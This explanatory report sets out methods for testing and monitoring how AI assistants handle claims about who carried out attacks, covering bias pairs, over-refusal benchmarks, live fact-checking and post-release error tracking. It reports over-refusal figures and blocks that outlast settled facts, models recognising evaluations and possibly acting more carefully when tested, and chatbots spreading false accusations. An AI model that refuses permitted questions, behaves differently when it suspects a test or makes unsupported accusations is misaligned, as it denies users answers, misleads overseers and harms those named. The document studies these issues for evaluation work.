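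A model that is even-handed when the facts are clear may not be when they are unclear. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave three models evidence about German and Dutch parties' positions, then removed it, made it vague or added a contradictory passage. They penalised both false certainty and false uncertainty. With clear German evidence, the models averaged 97%, and scores for individual parties ranged from 94% to 99%. With contradictory evidence, the average fell to 80%. When the evidence was missing, Qwen's score for the left-wing party Die Linke was 28 points below its score for the other parties. Two of the three models usually noted that the evidence was missing but then answered from memory. After an attack, a model that does this could fill a gap in the evidence with a stereotype, so most of the swapped pairs should concern unsettled claims.

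Testers should count the results pair by pair. Suppose that in 24 of 100 pairs, an assistant withholds the fact for only one of the two groups. If it favours each group 12 times, it is inconsistent but not biased overall. If the split is 20 to 4, the assistant is probably biased. Comparing only each group's withholding rate would reveal the bias in the second case but not the inconsistency in the first.

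An assistant can be consistent about when it withholds a fact and still be uneven in tone. *Clash of Languages* (2026) follows a rubric from Anthropic to score paired answers for even-handedness, refusal and hedging. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares tone and helpfulness on matched subjects such as Obama and Reagan. In a test about attacks, a grader would look for answers that call one suspect "alleged" and the other a terrorist on the same evidence.

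*Clash of Languages* also found that models' political neutrality shifts with the prompt's language, so the developer should repeat the swaps in every language the assistant supports. Translating English questions isn't enough, because the rumours and reliable pages differ between languages. Suzgun and colleagues avoided this problem by basing their questions on local journalists' articles.

Swapping groups can change how plausible an attack is, as well as the politics, because one pair of groups may be in a real local conflict. An assistant that takes this into account isn't necessarily biased. A third version with the labels "Group A" and "Group B" helps show how much the names affect the answer.

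### What existing tests measure

Most tests of over-refusal check whether a model turns down harmless requests that sound harmful. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 of them, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. It helped expose models that refused anything with an alarming word, but current models refuse almost none of its questions. Jordan (2026) ran it in August 2026 alongside two harder tests, in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. The figures are the percentage of harmless prompts each model refused.

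| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

The table covers only refusals that the model wrote. A classifier, which is separate software, blocked a further 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Opus 5. In total, users would have gone without an answer 23.6% of the time, more often than with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Retraining the model would leave most of those prompts unanswered, because the classifier would still block them.

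Counting refusals by their opening words is also unreliable. Across all of Jordan's prompts, that method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while two AI judges that read the answers found a rate of 20.9%. The model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. Opus 5 refused in a more conversational way, so the same method missed some of its refusals.

Anthropic reported much lower refusal rates for Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's own set of harmless requests, which covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model refused none of them without standing instructions and 0.34% with the instructions used in Anthropic's app. Those instructions also raised the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%, a much larger change than the increase in refusals of harmless ones. These tests did not include the extra safeguards in Anthropic's released products, which caused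 most of Opus 5's lost answers on OR-Bench-Hard.

A good score on any of these tests is weak evidence of how a model will handle accusations. A model can answer every harmless question about killing a computer process and still refuse to name a convicted murderer. *RefusalBench* (2025) comes closer, because it gives models flawed documents and counts the questions they wrongly refuse separately from those they wrongly answer. But it has no questions where a wrong answer would be more dangerous because a crowd had gathered.

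NewsGuard's audits use current news. Eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). The audits use provably false claims, so they can't show whether an assistant withholds a claim that might be true. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint project with NewsGuard, chatbots left false narratives unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. Some users who don't get an answer from an assistant will try a search engine, so a developer should test the same questions there too.

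*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test of live events. It is designed for monthly updates, and the first edition has 4,392 claims about 737 events from November 2025. Models judge each claim as real, fake or ambiguous, using evidence that stops three days before the headline, on the day itself, or three days after. Human reviewers changed the correct label to "ambiguous" wherever the evidence available by that point was too thin.

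When only the earliest evidence was available, "ambiguous" was the right label for 3,698 claims. A program that always gave that answer would have been 84% accurate and beaten all 18 models, the best of which reached 83%. Xu and colleagues therefore also report a score that gives equal weight to the three labels, "real", "fake" and "ambiguous". By that measure the program would get about 30%, while GPT-5.2 got 64%. Llama-3.3-70B got 34%, mostly because it kept choosing "real" or "fake" without enough evidence.

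LiveFact covers the evidence half of the four-group test well, though only in English and without pictures. It doesn't measure danger, and three days is a long time after an attack, since the crowd reached the Southport mosque in less than a day and a half.

### Why a good score may mislead

As in training, a replay is unreliable if the model has already learned how the event turned out. Fable 5.1, which has a knowledge cutoff in June 2026, could probably reject the false Southport name from memory. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) tells models the date and instructs them not to use later information, but a model can't reliably set aside what it knows. LiveFact replaces the names with fictional ones and counts how often the verdict changes, but a model may still recognise a knife attack on a children's dance class. The safest method is to collect the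 assistant's answers during new events and grade them afterwards.

Invented events avoid this problem but are easier to recognise as tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro could rank the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. A model that searches for Harnby and finds no such town has an even stronger clue. If it is more careful when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how careful it is with users. The developer can check for this by comparing test results with a sample of real answers to similar questions.

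Graders may also disagree about what was known when. For example, a police statement might appear at 4:55, reach the search index at 5:20 and change at 6:00 without a note. Wack and Warren had two people classify 100 of Grok's replies as true, false, mixed or declined. The two coders agreed on 84%, and nearly all their disagreements were about whether a verdict was mixed. When both chose either true or false, they agreed 99% of the time. Graders of attribution claims will likewise probably have the most trouble deciding whether a claim was settled. They should see only what was available at the hour in question, and the developer should report disputed cases separately.

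The test has to count unsupported accusations rather than attacks, because attacks are too rare. Suppose each false accusation adds a one in 1,000 chance of an attack. An assistant that makes 20 would cause 0.02 attacks on average, and one that makes ten would cause 0.01. Nobody could detect that difference, and it would be unethical to let an assistant make thousands of false accusations to try. Counting unsupported accusations assumes that fewer of them means less danger.

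### Monitoring after release

After release, the developer should record each claim the assistant makes about who carried out a recent attack, along with the time and the sources. Once the police or a court establish the facts, staff can count the errors per thousand answers. Press reports about Grok's mistakes never included that rate. Staff should also check claims that turned out to be true, because some may have been lucky guesses.

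The time to correction runs from when a reliable source publishes the facts until the assistant stops repeating the error. An average can hide the worst cases, such as when Grok occasionally repeated its false claim about who the hero of the Bondi attack was, hours after correcting itself. The developer should therefore report how long it took for, say, 99% of answers to be right. For public replies, it should also measure how long the wrong post stayed up and whether the people who received it got a correction.

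The developer should also measure how long the assistant takes to state a claim plainly once it is settled. Users rarely complain about accusations an assistant didn't make, so staff have to sample cases where it withheld an answer and look for ones where the reason for withholding no longer applied. This check would have caught Meta AI's block on questions about the Trump shooting within a day, because the FBI had identified the gunman by the next morning.

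People the assistant names need a way to complain even if they aren't customers. Christi Hill might never have used Grok, and someone in hiding can't wait a week for a reply. A complaint should trigger an immediate check of the evidence. If it triggered automatic removal, a convicted murderer could use it to suppress an accurate answer. Complaints will undercount the people affected, since many will never learn what an assistant told strangers about them in private chats.

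Corrections by other users are a poor substitute. Wack and Warren found that X displayed a Community Note on only 3.3% of the original posts that users had asked Grok to check. Among the 5,384 questioned posts that were replies, only one had a displayed note. Grok's public answers are also replies, so Community Notes would leave nearly all of an assistant's false accusations uncorrected. X's rules also prevent it from displaying a note that confirms a true post, so a note could not confirm one that the assistant had wrongly cast doubt on.
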